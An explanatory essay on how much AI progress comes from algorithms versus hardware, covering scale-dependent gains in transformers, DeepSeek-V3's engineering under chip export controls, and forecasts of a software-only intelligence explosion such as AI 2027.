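| Part of the method | What it does | Change tested | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function | Turns each artificial neuron's input into an output | GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17× |
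| Positional encoding | Tells the model the order of the tokens | Sinusoidal to rotary | 1.44× |
| Normalization | Keeps numbers inside the network in a steady range | Applied after each step to applied before it | 1.87× |
| Optimizer | Decides how to adjust the parameters | SGD to AdamW | 1.87× |
| Learning-rate schedule | Changes the size of adjustments during training | Any of three common schedules | Under 1.05× |

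The gains also overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer with four old components. The modern version was 1.33 times as efficient, well below the 3.43 times expected from multiplying the separate gains. They compare testing one old component in a modern model to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would probably work worse there than in the original Model T, so the test would exaggerate how much engines had improved. Dettmers expected related ideas to overlap in this way, and they did in these small models.

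The modern transformer's advantage over the LSTM was also smaller than predicted. It was 6.28 times as efficient, rather than 16.66 times. An LSTM reads one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, while a transformer can look directly at any earlier token. Gundlach and colleagues then added estimates from other studies for improvements they hadn't tested: about 2-fold for mixtures of experts, 3-fold for better data and 1.6-fold for better tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. The total was still under 100-fold, far too small to explain the 22,000-fold gain.

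### Gains that grow with compute

Most of the missing gain depended on scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the transformers improved faster as compute increased. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* quotes the study's figures for the transformer's lead over the LSTM: about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP, 28-fold at 10¹⁷ and, by extrapolation, about 91-fold at the amount of compute researchers used when they introduced the transformer in 2017. Between the first two figures, each tenfold increase in compute slightly more than doubled the lead on average.

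The other change whose benefit depended strongly on scale was a new rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, later of Anthropic, and his colleagues published a rule that favoured larger models. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that developers should increase data in proportion to model size, at about 20 tokens per parameter, and demonstrated this with a model called Chinchilla. The old rule wastes more compute as training runs grow, so the new one helps larger runs more.

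At the scale of 2023's training runs, which Gundlach and colleagues take as 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, they estimate these gains:

352 (LSTM to transformer) × 3.7 (new rule for data) × 2.6 (everything independent of scale) ≈ 3,360

Measured in orders of magnitude, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total gain, and the transformer alone accounts for 72%. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate of 22,000-fold, a gap the researchers think better data, tokenizers or many small inventions might fill. For a small lab using 10¹⁶ FLOP, the whole gain over the period may be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law.

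The exact total is uncertain. The paper's abstract gives 6,930-fold, about twice the figure in its revised text. Nobody trained an LSTM with 10²² FLOP, so the largest number comes from extending a trend across several orders of magnitude. If transformers' lead over LSTMs grew 25% more slowly on a logarithmic scale, the estimate at 2023's scale would be about four times smaller. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that LSTMs might also have done better if researchers had spent as many years tuning large ones as they have spent on transformers. Still, the effect is so large that a substantial error would not eliminate it, and other researchers had already found in 2021 that transformers scale better than LSTMs on speech.

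### Dividing the credit

When an idea's value depends on the amount of training compute, there is no single answer to how much of the progress came from ideas. Suppose a lab starts with an LSTM trained with 10¹⁷ FLOP and ends with a transformer trained with 10²¹. By the figures above, switching to the transformer gives a 28-fold gain at the smaller scale and about a 610-fold gain at the larger one. The final model therefore matches an LSTM trained with 610 times 10²¹ FLOP, so the lab's effective compute has grown about 6 million-fold.

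The transformer's share of the progress depends on whether we count it before or after the hardware. If we count the hardware first, it accounts for a 10,000-fold gain and the transformer for a further 610-fold, which is about 41% of the total in orders of magnitude. If we count the transformer first, it accounts for a 28-fold gain, or only 21%, and the hardware accounts for the rest. Both calculations are correct. They differ because about a fifth of the progress required both the transformer and the larger computer.

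The choice of baseline can make algorithms appear to improve steadily when they haven't changed. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer that trains mixture-of-experts models with the same methods every year but with more and more compute. The developer's algorithmic efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but doesn't grow when measured against an ordinary transformer, where the advantage stays at about twofold. A forecaster who projected the 63% forward would count growth in hardware twice, once as physical compute and again as algorithmic progress.

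Epoch AI has similarly sorted advances into compute-dependent and compute-independent ones. Compute-dependent advances, such as the transformer, give most of their benefit in large runs. Rotary encoding and layer normalization are compute-independent, and each improved efficiency about 1.7-fold in the underlying experiments by Sanderson and colleagues. A lab whose hardware can't grow can more safely base its expectations on the compute-independent advances, whose gains so far have been small.

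A large lab with a fixed stock of chips could still make large gains. The transformer's advantage was small in 2017 partly because computers were less powerful. If someone discovered an equally good design today, a lab that already trains with 10²⁵ FLOP could get the large-scale benefit immediately, using the chips it has. Ho and colleagues make a related point about a software-driven intelligence explosion: scale-dependent ideas could bring larger gains at a fixed compute budget if that budget is already large. Scale dependence puts small developers at a disadvantage and undermines projections of past rates onto constant hardware, but it is compatible with large jumps at the leading labs. Gundlach and colleagues criticize forecasts such as AI 2027 for assuming smooth gains regardless of compute.

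Such a design could be hard to recognise, though, because an idea that helps only at large scale may look mediocre, or even harmful, in the small trials researchers use to screen ideas. A lab short of compute might therefore discard it.

It is unclear how much all this affects the sixfold figure. Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test whether gains depend on scale, so they assumed that they don't. But their estimate rests largely on recent language models, built well after the switch from LSTMs, so the switch can't explain it. Gundlach and colleagues stop at 2023 and ran no experiments on data or on reasoning, two likely sources of the more recent gains. They cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth about a tenfold increase in computing for pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. However, reasoning models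 take much more computing to run.

### OpenAI's record of prediction

In November 2026 OpenAI released a rare series of internal measurements. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by Jakub Pachocki, reports how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, before any further training for particular skills. The measure is log-perplexity, which is another name for loss:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

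On a dataset drawn from OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, where lower is better. A model from 2026 scored about 0.76, and Pachocki reports that it began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

Most of that improvement was recent. Cotra, who now works at the AI evaluation group METR, analysed the series with two colleagues. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times faster.

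The series doesn't show how much of the acceleration came from ideas. Pachocki attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only a smaller part to AI doing the research. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) describes a possible explanation, without claiming to know that it is what happened. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and, in a few quick steps, applied the research it had accumulated and used its idle hardware. If so, the curve bends sharply because old ideas and new hardware were put to use at the same time, and the pace of discovery may not have changed much. Separating the effects of ideas and hardware would require the compute used for each model and a scaling law for the same dataset.

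Loss also misses a large part of algorithmic progress. Kaplan, by then Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with his own company's loss curve and a comparison between loss and general capability. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
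|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predict text almost equally well, but their capability scores differ by 22 points. Most of that difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but is less capable, so a limit based on loss, the measure of error in predicting text, would have stopped GPT-4.5 first. Kaplan found a smaller effect of the same kind in Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. A study of pretraining alone would record almost no progress among those three.

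These figures show that neither the size of the pretraining run nor its loss reliably predicts what the finished model can do. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, so the figures aren't evidence that ideas work without hardware.

### Kaplan's two claims

In the same article, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. He also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both claims can be true, because researchers need compute to develop the algorithms that improve new models.

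The size of Anthropic's training runs supports the first claim. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports a clarification that the company's figure of under 10²⁶ FLOP for most of its 2026 models includes reinforcement learning. That is less than five times the estimate for GPT-4 three years earlier, although these models are far more capable. If algorithms improved threefold a year over those three years, they multiplied effective compute by 27, which accounts for about two-thirds of its growth on a logarithmic scale. If they improved sixfold a year, they multiplied it by 216 and account for about three-quarters. A reply to backslashN points out that "most" leaves room for some runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, so Anthropic's largest models may be an exception. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a similar share, estimating by judgement that algorithmic progress makes up perhaps 60 to 80%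 of overall AI progress. It also lists compute for experiments among the inputs to algorithmic progress.

Estimates of algorithmic efficiency include only the compute used in the final training run. They leave out the compute used for the trial runs, failed ideas and tests at larger scale that came before it. A method that cuts the final run's compute to a sixth therefore counts as a sixfold gain, however much compute it took to discover.

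Some algorithmic improvements have taken little compute to develop. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates the compute used to develop the pretraining innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which came from a Chinese lab with restricted access to chips. RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalization, took about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. FlashAttention took about 6.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so a single run of 10²⁵ FLOP uses as much compute as some 16,000 projects of that size. ZeRO, which divides a model's memory among many chips, took negligible compute but needed a much more powerful cluster than the other two.

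These figures count against any claim that every useful idea requires an enormous computer. They are less reassuring about the next transformer, whose value might show only in large trials, and a lab that tests a hundred ideas for every one it keeps has to pay for all of them. McCandlish holds both of Kaplan's views. IT之家 reports that he expects capabilities to grow faster as AI takes over more algorithmic research, even if training runs don't get much larger, and that he still regards compute as an important foundation. (METR had found a month earlier that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).)

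A hypothetical example shows how both claims can be true. Suppose a lab has 10²⁷ FLOP for research and training in a year and uses 5 × 10²⁵ of it to train its main model. If it lost half its chips, it could still train a model of the same size, and an outsider who looked only at that training run would see no shortage. But the compute left for experiments would fall from 9.5 × 10²⁶ to 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the lab would have to test fewer ideas or test them at smaller scale.

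## DeepSeek-V3: research under a limit on chips

US export controls stop Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to Chinese companies, so the controls offer a rough test of whether better ideas can replace hardware. The best-known result came in December 2024 from DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s to train a model that came close to the leading American ones. Meta had used about eleven times as many, 30.84 million hours on H100s, to train Llama 3.1 405B, according to *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025).

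The H800 is an H100 that Nvidia weakened to comply with the controls. It does AI arithmetic just as fast, but it exchanges data with other GPUs in the same server at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. DeepSeek also had fewer chips than it could have used. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), the company's paper on its hardware, reports that DeepSeek's network could have connected 16,384 GPUs, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" held it to just over 2,000.

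In DeepSeek's tests, V3 scored 87.1% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, compared with 84.4% for Llama 3.1 405B. On a test of competition mathematics, V3 scored 61.6% and Llama 49.0%. Both tests used the models before post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Llama was slightly better at predicting ordinary text, so part of V3's lead may come from its training data, to which DeepSeek had added more mathematics and code. After post-training, V3 solved 42.0% of the problems in a version of SWE-bench, compared with 50.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 38.8% for GPT-4o.

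### Four ways to save hardware

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them for any one token. In most layers, one expert handles every token, and a scoring step picks 8 more from a pool of 256. Zhao and colleagues put the training compute at about 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token. Both models trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the difference in compute per token accounts for nearly the whole gap in chip-hours.

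The design reduces arithmetic, but the chips still have to hold all 671 billion parameters. It also works well only if tokens are spread about evenly among the experts. When most tokens go to a few experts, the GPUs that hold those experts fall behind while the others wait. Developers usually penalize uneven use during training, but the penalty can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead lowers an expert's score a little when it is overloaded and raises it when it is underused. On a trial model with 229 billion parameters, switching to this method raised the score on a programming test from 40.2% to 46.3%, though the MMLU score fell from 68.3% to 67.2%.

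Latent attention mainly saves memory when the model is running. A transformer keeps a record of the tokens it has already processed, called the key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to process them again. V3 compresses each token's record to 576 numbers per layer, where its 128 parallel attention units would otherwise need 32,768. At two bytes per number, its 61 layers need:

576 × 61 × 2 = 70,272 bytes per token

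Llama 3.1 405B needs about 516,000 bytes per token. For a text of 100,000 tokens, V3 needs 7 gigabytes and Llama needs 52. V3 has to do extra arithmetic to save this memory. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* calculates that attention takes as much arithmetic as the rest of V3 once a text passes about 5,000 tokens, compared with about 50,000 for the smaller Llama 3 70B. Doing more arithmetic to save memory is often worthwhile on chips that calculate faster than they can fetch data, which is the problem Dettmers complained about.

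Eight-bit arithmetic saves time and memory. But eight bits cover a narrow range, and scaling a large group of numbers to fit one unusually big one makes the rest lose detail. DeepSeek therefore scales numbers in small groups, such as 128 at a time for the data passing through the model, and keeps attention and a few other sensitive steps at higher precision. The H800 also adds up 8-bit products with only about 14 bits of precision, which produced errors of nearly 2% in a preliminary test, so DeepSeek moves the running total to more precise circuits after every 128 products. With these fixes, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss in a 16-bit run.

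The last method deals with slow links. V3's experts in each layer sit on 64 GPUs in eight servers, so almost every token has to travel between GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that one leg of this traffic would take over 11 days at the speed of the links between servers, and that all the legs together could easily take longer than the actual run's 55 days. DeepSeek says communication and calculation take roughly equal time, so a chip that alternated between them would calculate only about half the time. Its scheduling method, DualPipe, feeds data through the model from both ends at once. A GPU can then calculate on one batch while another batch is in transit, which at best halves the running time.

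### The hardware behind the ideas

DeepSeek fitted much of this work closely to the H800. Links inside a server are about three times as fast as links between servers, so V3 sends each token to experts in at most four servers and uses the faster links within them. The engineers set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units, about 15%, to manage communication. They also avoided a common way of splitting each calculation among several GPUs because it needs faster links than the H800 has. Some of these changes only recovered performance that an H100 would have offered from the start. DeepSeek dropped the four-server limit in its next major model.

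Finding out which ideas worked also took a lot of compute. DeepSeek tested 8-bit arithmetic, the new way of balancing experts and a training task in which the model predicts two tokens ahead, each on a model of about 16 billion parameters and again on one of about 230 billion. At six FLOP per active parameter per token, a single small trial took about 1.9 × 10²² FLOP, some 30 times Barnett's estimate for the whole development of FlashAttention. If every comparison needed two separate runs, these trials add up to about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly a fifth of the 3.3 × 10²⁴ in the main pretraining run. That total excludes failed ideas, such as a coarser form of 8-bit rounding that made a 16-billion-parameter model's training break down.

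### The price of the run and the price of the programme

DeepSeek priced its chip time at $2 an hour, which gives a total of $5.576 million. This is roughly what it would cost to repeat the final training run using the method DeepSeek had already developed. Many people took it for the cost of creating V3, though DeepSeek stated that it excludes earlier research and experiments. Others suspected DeepSeek of hiding costs, but Epoch AI found no evidence of that and thought the reported hours were, if anything, high for a model of this design.

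In *DeepSeek Debates*, written for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost of DeepSeek's whole programme at about $1.6 billion for servers and $944 million for operating them. They believe DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 GPUs of the H100's generation, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s.

These numbers are very uncertain. The firm qualifies its chip counts with "we believe" and refers readers to a separate model for the details. It seems more confident that DeepSeek has spent over $500 million on hardware in its history. The $1.6 billion isn't the price of V3, because DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, which used some for trading, and because servers last for years and serve many projects. But even a fraction of those chips would have left a lot of room for experiments. Ten thousand H800s running for a year supply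 nearly 88 million chip-hours, 31 times as many as V3's final training took.

### Twenty per cent or thirty-seven

Published figures for V3's model FLOP utilization range from about 20% to 37%, although everyone starts from the same run. The speed that each chip achieved is easy to work out:

3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP ÷ (2.664 million hours × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second

The disagreement is over the peak speed to divide by. Two bloggers, kaimit, in *DeepSeek V3 & R1 Demystified*, and Baobao Algorithm Notes, in *How Efficient Is DeepSeek V3?*, chose the peaks for different number formats, and Epoch AI assumed a slower version of the chip:

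| Calculation | Peak speed assumed (trillion FLOP per second) | Utilization |
|---|---|---|
| kaimit | 1,700 (8-bit) | 20.2% |
| Epoch AI | 1,500 (8-bit) | about 23% |
| Baobao Algorithm Notes | 989.5 (16-bit) | 36–37% |

Baobao Algorithm Notes also counts the arithmetic in attention, which raises the result slightly. Dividing by the 8-bit peak gives a better measure of how much of the chip went unused, and the result is close to the 20% that Fu cites for training runs in general. But DeepSeek could not have used all of the remaining 80%. Epoch AI points out that it reached only 23% despite remarkable efforts, because mixture-of-experts models have to move so much data.

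The 16-bit peak is more useful for comparing V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, which reportedly ran at 38% of that peak. By this measure the two runs look almost equally efficient, and each chip did about the same amount of arithmetic per hour. It seems that the extra speed of 8-bit arithmetic roughly offset the extra communication, and that V3 was cheap because it needed far less arithmetic in total.

### A broken limit or an ordinary trend

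The programmer Simon Willison took V3 as proof that a developer could train a frontier-class model, at least by 2024's standards, for under $6 million. In *DeepSeek v3*, he quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who remarked that this level of capability was supposed to need closer to 16,000 GPUs. On this reading, good engineering made up for having about 14,000 fewer chips.

Patel and colleagues saw V3 as a normal step on an existing trend. They cited an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls fourfold a year, and a claim by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that it may fall tenfold. V3 beat GPT-4o on many tests, but GPT-4o was already seven months old when V3 came out.

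The size of V3's efficiency gain depends on which older model it is compared with. V3 took one-eleventh as much compute to train as Llama 3.1 405B, which came out five months earlier, but Llama did not use a mixture of experts and so was a poor guide to the most efficient methods of its day. GPT-4 came out 21 months before V3 and took 6.4 times as much compute to train, which implies a gain of 2.9-fold a year. V3 was the better model, so the real gain was larger, but a sixfold yearly trend would allow for a 23-fold reduction in compute over the same period. Epoch AI's best guess was that DeepSeek remained about six months behind the leading US labs in software efficiency.

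The trend reading fits this evidence better. It still gives ideas a large role, since the trend consists mostly of improvements in methods and data, and DeepSeek stayed close to it with a modest training run. DeepSeek may also have benefited from other companies' hardware, because some of its training data seems to have come from OpenAI's models, according to Patel and colleagues.

V3 is also a weaker test of export controls than it first appears, because High-Flyer bought 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips in 2021, before any restrictions. Patel and colleagues say that delays in the controls explain how DeepSeek got such a large cluster. Josephson argues that controls slow progress by making it harder to discover and test ideas that depend on scale, and he counts V3's most important methods among those ideas. His team experimented on a model of 165 million parameters and lacked the compute to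 test a full mixture of experts, so his claim about V3 rests on other people's published work, though it is consistent with the size of DeepSeek's trials.

### The 2026 models and Huawei's chips

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes DeepSeek's next generation of models. The larger one, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. By the six-FLOP rule, that took about 10²⁵ FLOP, three times as much as V3 and less than half as much as GPT-4. The smaller V4-Flash took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter less than V3, but in DeepSeek's tests its base model beat the base model of V3.2, an updated V3, on most benchmarks. DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro is about three to six months behind the best models in reasoning, so the company's lag doesn't seem to have grown.

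Running the models has also become more efficient. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro uses 27% as much arithmetic per token as V3.2 and 10% as much cache memory. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a further change that nearly halves the work of processing a prompt. Software from outside DeepSeek helped too. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) found in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* that output from the same Nvidia B200 chips rose from about 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens per second per megawatt in about six weeks. On an AMD chip, programmers achieved a gain of more than 100-fold in 26 days, but they started from a version so slow that each user got only one or two tokens a second.

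DeepSeek still "cannot buy the compute it needs", according to Shan and Patel (2026) in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*. They add that Huawei, which makes Ascend AI chips, lacks a leading lab to prove the chips' worth. DeepSeek released Ascend versions of much of its low-level software on 30 September 2026, and Shan and Patel expect the company to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028.

So far the Ascend chips have mostly run finished models. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek launches 1.6 trillion parameter V4 on Huawei chips* reported that DeepSeek had trained V4 on them, but TechNode's later *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) contradicts this, citing industry sources who describe training as a new role for the chips, planned for the next model. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reported the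 Shenzhen government's claim that a Huawei-led team had post-trained V4-Pro on 1,000 Ascend chips. Post-training can be a small job, however, and took only 5,000 of V3's 2.788 million chip-hours. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, noted that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training.

If DeepSeek trains V5 on Ascend chips, it will have eased its chip shortage with more hardware, and it will have had to rewrite its software to do so. It would be unlikely to take on that work if two years of efficiency gains had met its need for compute.

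## AI 2027 and the argument over a software-only intelligence explosion

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) imagine a Chinese lab, DeepCent, that is short of chips, as DeepSeek is. By August 2027 DeepCent has stolen a leading American model and is using it for research, but it advances at half the pace of its American rival, mainly because it has half as much compute. Contrary to what Dettmers's complaint would suggest, hardware limits progress in this forecast, which is probably the best known to come out of the rationalist community. Its disputed claim is that once AI systems do AI research, software can improve enormously within months while the stock of chips grows no faster than usual. Forecasters call this a software-only intelligence explosion.

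### The scenario

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the scenario AI 2027 with the forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that concentrates on building AI to speed up AI research. AI 2027 tracks the effect with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier reaches 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 10 that June and about 50 that September.

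For the later steps, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, estimated how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next without help from AI and without more hardware. They then simulated how much AI would shorten each step:

| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Progress multiplier | Time to the next milestone for humans alone (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: does all the coding in AI research faster than the best human, and cheaply | March 2027 | 5 | 4 years |
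| Superhuman AI researcher: does the same for all AI research | August 2027 | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: far better than the best human researcher | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years |
| Superintelligence: far better than the best human at every mental task | December 2027 | 2,000 | – |

The human-only times add up to 118 years of research, which the scenario fits into nine months. These estimates are very rough: the longest, 95 years, is the middle of an 80% range that runs from 2.4 years to a million. Even if a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, the authors' 80% range for superintelligence would run from June 2027 to some time after 2100. In a December 2025 note, they acknowledge that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

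Kokotajlo and Lifland assume no growth in training compute in these calculations. In AI 2027 itself, compute keeps growing at its normal speed and algorithms account for about half of AI progress, so a tenfold multiplier speeds up overall progress only about fivefold. OpenBrain is also short of compute for experiments. By September 2027 it runs 300,000 AI researchers at 50 times human speed, equivalent to the thinking of 15 million people, but this speeds up algorithmic progress only about 50-fold.

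Training runs in the scenario are larger than many real ones. OpenBrain's public model of late 2025 used 10²⁷ FLOP, while most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than a tenth of that.

### How the authors changed their dates

When AI 2027 came out, its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their median dates were later. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030.

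In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the median forecast for full automation of coding three to five years later. It attributed the change mainly to better modelling of how much AI speeds up research before fully automating it, and less to new evidence. The earlier forecast had overestimated the speedup from partial automation.

The forecasts then moved earlier. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shifted Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead judged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that events were moving at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace.

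That update also introduced a simple method for estimating when coding would be fully automated. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, that the excess over normal speed doubled every five months, and that full automation would come at about 20 times normal speed. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and puts full automation at about May 2028.

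In November METR attributed most of the doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. Even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of so large an effect by then at less than 4%. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance somewhat below 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence behind METR's estimate.

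A forecast that moves by years in both directions within 20 months isn't precise, though it would be worse if the forecasters had ignored what they learned. All these dates are estimates of when AI will be able to do the research, which is a separate question from how fast progress would go after that.

### A feedback loop in one equation

The fullest recent treatment comes from Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a group that includes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and the neural-network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They use the economists' version of Bostrom's formula, with E now standing for research labour instead of compute for experiments:

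dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software. As before, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, while λ now measures how much extra labour helps.

The feedback enters when AI does all the research. If A measures how cheaply a lab can run its AI researchers, doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many of them, so E grows in proportion to A. If A measures how efficiently the lab can train a model, better software brings more capable researchers rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues assume that E still grows in proportion, which they call potentially questionable. Replacing E with a multiple of A gives:

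growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises as software improves if λ is larger than β, or equivalently, if the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, are greater than 1.

For their example, Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.4. The difference between λ and β is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long. A tenfold faster pace requires log₂(10) ÷ 0.39, or about 8.5 doublings. They round this up to nine and assume that the first takes 4.5 months, which is close to the sixfold yearly gain in training efficiency:

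4.5 months × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. If efficiency were instead tripling each year at the start, the 17 months would become about 29, because each doubling would take proportionally longer. Uncertainty about how fast efficiency is improving now therefore affects the date of the acceleration but not whether it happens.

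The sign of λ − β matters much more. Suppose λ is 0.8 and β is 1, so r is 0.8. Each doubling then takes 15% longer than the one before, and the same nine doublings, which make software 512 times better, take a little over six years. If a human workforce of constant size did the research, with β still at 1, each doubling would take twice as long as the last, and nine would take about 190 years. Automating research could therefore make a very large difference even when r is too low for an explosion.

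### How well anyone knows r

Chan and colleagues take their values from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), which gives estimates of r for three subfields of AI research. The central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values at which progress would fade.

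Growing compute may have pushed these estimates up. If software improves at a steady percentage rate, the equation implies that A doubles r times for each doubling of research labour. If software doubled 14 times while the number of researchers doubled ten times, r would be 1.4. But if five of those 14 doublings were possible only because labs were also buying more chips, researchers alone account for nine, and r falls to 0.9. Chan and colleagues raise this problem themselves and give the transformer as an example, since its advantage grows with the amount of compute. In a software-only explosion the number of chips stops growing, so the lower figure applies.

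The value of λ is another reason for suspicion. At 1.40, ten times as many researchers would produce 25 times as much progress. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. AI 2027 is far more cautious. Its 15 million researchers are about 5,000 times OpenBrain's earlier staff of some 3,000, and a 50-fold gain from that much extra labour corresponds to a λ below 0.5. If λ were 1 and r stayed at 1.4, the tenfold pace in Chan and colleagues' example would arrive after about 23 months instead of 17, so correcting λ weakens the conclusion less than lowering r does.

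Other errors could push the estimates in the opposite direction. Most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, which have been large. They also treat a better researcher as equivalent to more researchers, although a brilliant researcher may do work that no number of mediocre ones could. Ho and Whitfill measured labour by counting the people who published papers in each field, which can miss people in neighbouring fields or include people who contributed little.

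The existing estimates make r above 1 plausible, but I wouldn't be justified in calling it established.

### Ideas that get harder to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that fields such as chip design, agriculture and drug development need more and more researchers to maintain the same rate of progress. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad gives this pattern as one of several reasons to doubt an intelligence explosion, which would have to outpace the growing difficulty many times in a row. He thinks its proponents have given too little reason to expect that.

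The reply is that r already accounts for this difficulty through β. Under Moore's law, transistor counts doubled about every two years, or roughly 20 times over the four decades in question, while research effort doubled a little over four times. That is nearly five doublings of output for each doubling of effort, so r was far above 1 even though ideas were getting harder to find. This comparison favours the optimists, because Bloom and colleagues measured effort by spending, which also pays for equipment. Chan and colleagues note that r is lower when only labour grows.

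Thorstad's concern about persistence is harder to answer, because r must eventually drop below 1 as software approaches its limits. Nine doublings would use up fewer than three of the 13 orders of magnitude of improvement that Forethought thinks remain in software. If that estimate is roughly right, the limits wouldn't stop the acceleration in Chan and colleagues' example, but nobody knows whether r would stay constant over those doublings.

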